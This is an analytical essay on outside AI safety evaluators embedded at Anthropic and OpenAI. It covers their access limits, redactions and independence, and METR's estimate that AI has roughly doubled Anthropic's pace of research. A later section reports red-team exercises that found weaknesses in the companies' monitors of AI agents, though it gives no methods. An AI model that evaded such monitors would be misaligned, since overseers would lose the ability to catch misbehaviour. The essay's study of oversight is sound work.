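OpenAI has promised less than Altman did in September. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge, but he was pleased that it had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. He thought the agreements might well satisfy the accord, which shows how little the accord demands.

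Two of OpenAI's restrictions could keep important findings from the public. The first bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It also restricts Apollo's use of what staff know, and access to that knowledge is a major reason for putting evaluators inside the company.

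The other restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which are the kind outsiders already know least about. Transluce will examine at least one such model and send the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee can act on them.

The evaluators negotiated some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls it essential that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, so readers can give a reassuring report less weight if OpenAI refused most of them.

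OpenAI's principles also include having time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker. But if a report appears only after the fix, readers may not learn how long the problem lasted unless the evaluator is free to tell them.

None of the arrangements gives an evaluator a permanent place. Anthropic's promise of ongoing access for METR is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably withdraw it. The OpenAI pilots run for a few weeks or months, and OpenAI would have to agree to any extension. Charnock and colleagues had recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways for evaluators to escalate a problem. Transluce can escalate a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee.

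### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed product of these arrangements so far. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it a week later. Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the assessment is not a full test of that access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

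*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It learned when Anthropic had made each model available to most employees, so it could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Someone who followed only the public launches would have missed the unreleased ones, which may already have been helping staff build their successors.

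Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. The team would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR based the estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In its main calculation, METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

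That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers possible errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. With models from every developer included, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's models had also improved fairly slowly just before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. Data on newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

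METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip an experiment if it took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried many more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if people set up their experiments 12 times faster, they may still have to wait for a training run, and most of the extra experiments may lead nowhere.

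In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considered the main finding significant despite these limits, partly because METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### How far short of a doubling

Anthropic had already published its own view in its August Risk Report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed the public version to investors, reporting that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

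METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. It thought the public report would have been more informative if Anthropic had described the speed-up as about two.

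Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not tell from it that the company was so close to two or might already have passed it. This matters because Anthropic's promises to delay depend on a similar yardstick, two years of AI progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

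METR's later estimate does not settle whether AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, because the total speed-up is larger than the part caused by AI. If Anthropic now makes progress at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. On that simple calculation, AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the overall rate has tripled, the factor is about 2.1. METR would not have found either case surprising, so a careful evaluator with good access still could not say for certain whether AI's contribution was above or below a factor of two.

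The public learned about this disagreement because METR had seen both versions and could publish part of what it knew. But METR published its review nearly three months after Anthropic's report, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model. If AI keeps speeding up research, more and more progress will happen during a delay of that length.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it. METR has since reviewed two sections, on misalignment in October and on automated research in November. The November review was part of METR's wider assessment at Anthropic, so the trust probably did not request it. Neither the trust nor Anthropic seems to have announced any use of that power since August.

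### Trusting METR's judgement

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority" of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reported, without endorsing, Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. He defended them, saying the details had commercial value and could help rivals speed up their research.

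His argument is plausible, and anyone who wants AI development to slow down has some reason to accept it. A detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research would help every competitor. But the same argument could justify hiding almost anything about how the company trains its models, and outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic applied it too broadly.

METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. It said readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". They have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence as well as its honesty, because much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. Even the METR team did not agree unanimously on the main estimate. Another group of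 honest experts might have reached a different estimate from the same material.

A second evaluator with the same access could reduce this problem by writing its own report before reading the first. OpenAI's programme has no such second evaluator, because each of its four partners has a different task. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, stressed that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

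METR has worked under stricter publication terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered detailed questions. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could include in the public report. Under its newer terms with Anthropic, METR can at least disclose that information was redacted and whether a finding depends on it.

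Publishing the evidence would add little for some questions. If an evaluator finds a way past a company's monitoring, most outsiders only need to know that the flaw exists, how serious it is, and whether the company has fixed it. But when an estimate of the pace of AI progress is disputed, outsiders need the data to form their own view.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Four days after Altman's pledge, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. Gyges called the idea of METR as a check so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

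Some of the evidence for the first objection comes from METR itself, which disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem, because the rules for accountants would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to follow those rules.

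Few people know how to assess a frontier model, and many of them know one another, so a ban on social ties would exclude much of the expertise. But METR could keep staff with close friends at Anthropic off evaluations of that company, as an accounting firm would. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators are mainly financial. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it for money. OpenAI's rules for its evaluators also cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

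METR is fairly independent financially. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic let it use Claude free of charge, mostly to analyse data. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need fees from the companies it reviews. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. Goodfire's independence is less clear. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work for OpenAI looked much like a contractor's.

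The second objection is weaker than it was in September, but it still has force. METR's team has grown from the equivalent of two and a half people to six. Anthropic recently reassigned more than 100 technical employees to safety and security, so the evaluators can examine only a small part of what the company does. METR could use its new funding to hire more people if it can find them and Anthropic agrees to let them in.

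Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, because the law requires them, and a regulator can punish the bank for what they find. METR's only sanction is publicity. It could resign in public protest, but it would then lose its access to the company. An evaluator in that position may soften a criticism to keep its access, even if nobody pays it or asks it to.

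METR's record offers some reassurance. It controls its own methods and conclusions. In May it found that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the section's conclusion, and in November it criticised the company's public wording on a sensitive subject. But in four published reviews of risk at Anthropic since October 2025, METR has agreed with the company that the risk was low or very low. It may well have been right each time, but its independence will face a harder test if it concludes that the risk is high and Anthropic wants to continue.

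### What the companies gain

An evaluator who finds faults is useful to engineers. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An employee from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and also found several new weaknesses. METR published those results in October. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another such exercise, in which METR will look for bad behaviour that the company's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run.

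A company would probably pay outside attackers to test its monitors even if the results stayed secret. Staff who built a monitor may overlook the same attacks when they test it as when they designed it, and hiring a fresh attacker costs little compared with another incident like the one at Hugging Face. Goodfire's work should also last, because it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. But the engineering benefit does not depend on publication, so a company could keep the outside attackers and stop letting them publish.

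An assessment such as METR's estimate has less engineering value. It may help leaders by combining facts from many teams, particularly as Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the estimate seems to have mostly confirmed what he already thought. An internal analyst could give Anthropic much of this without the risk of leaks. That risk is real, though perhaps modest. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure, but it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

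An internal analyst can't provide credibility. Anthropic can point to METR to support its claim that it takes the risk of automated research seriously, and people are more likely to believe METR because it sometimes criticises the company. This gives Anthropic a reason to tolerate criticism, at least while regulators, journalists and former allies are watching. OpenAI's experience suggests that restrictions on evaluators reduce this benefit, since much of the coverage of its programme was about what they could not see.

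The November report was an easier test of Anthropic's tolerance than it might seem. The Associated Press covered it in a story that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which is uncomfortable for a company whose chief executive wants to slow the frontier down. But METR published the report two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut, and investors may have been pleased to read that the company was improving its products twice as fast as before. A report that Anthropic's monitoring had failed would not have pleased them.

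If public attention fades, a company can let these arrangements decay without breaking any promise that outsiders could enforce. It could approve requests more slowly, redact more, or let a pilot expire and describe it as a success. Outsiders would notice some of this because the evaluators may report on their own conditions. At OpenAI, the first sign may come in early 2027, when the company and Transluce intend to follow Transluce's pilot with a broader assessment and deeper access. They have not finalised the details.
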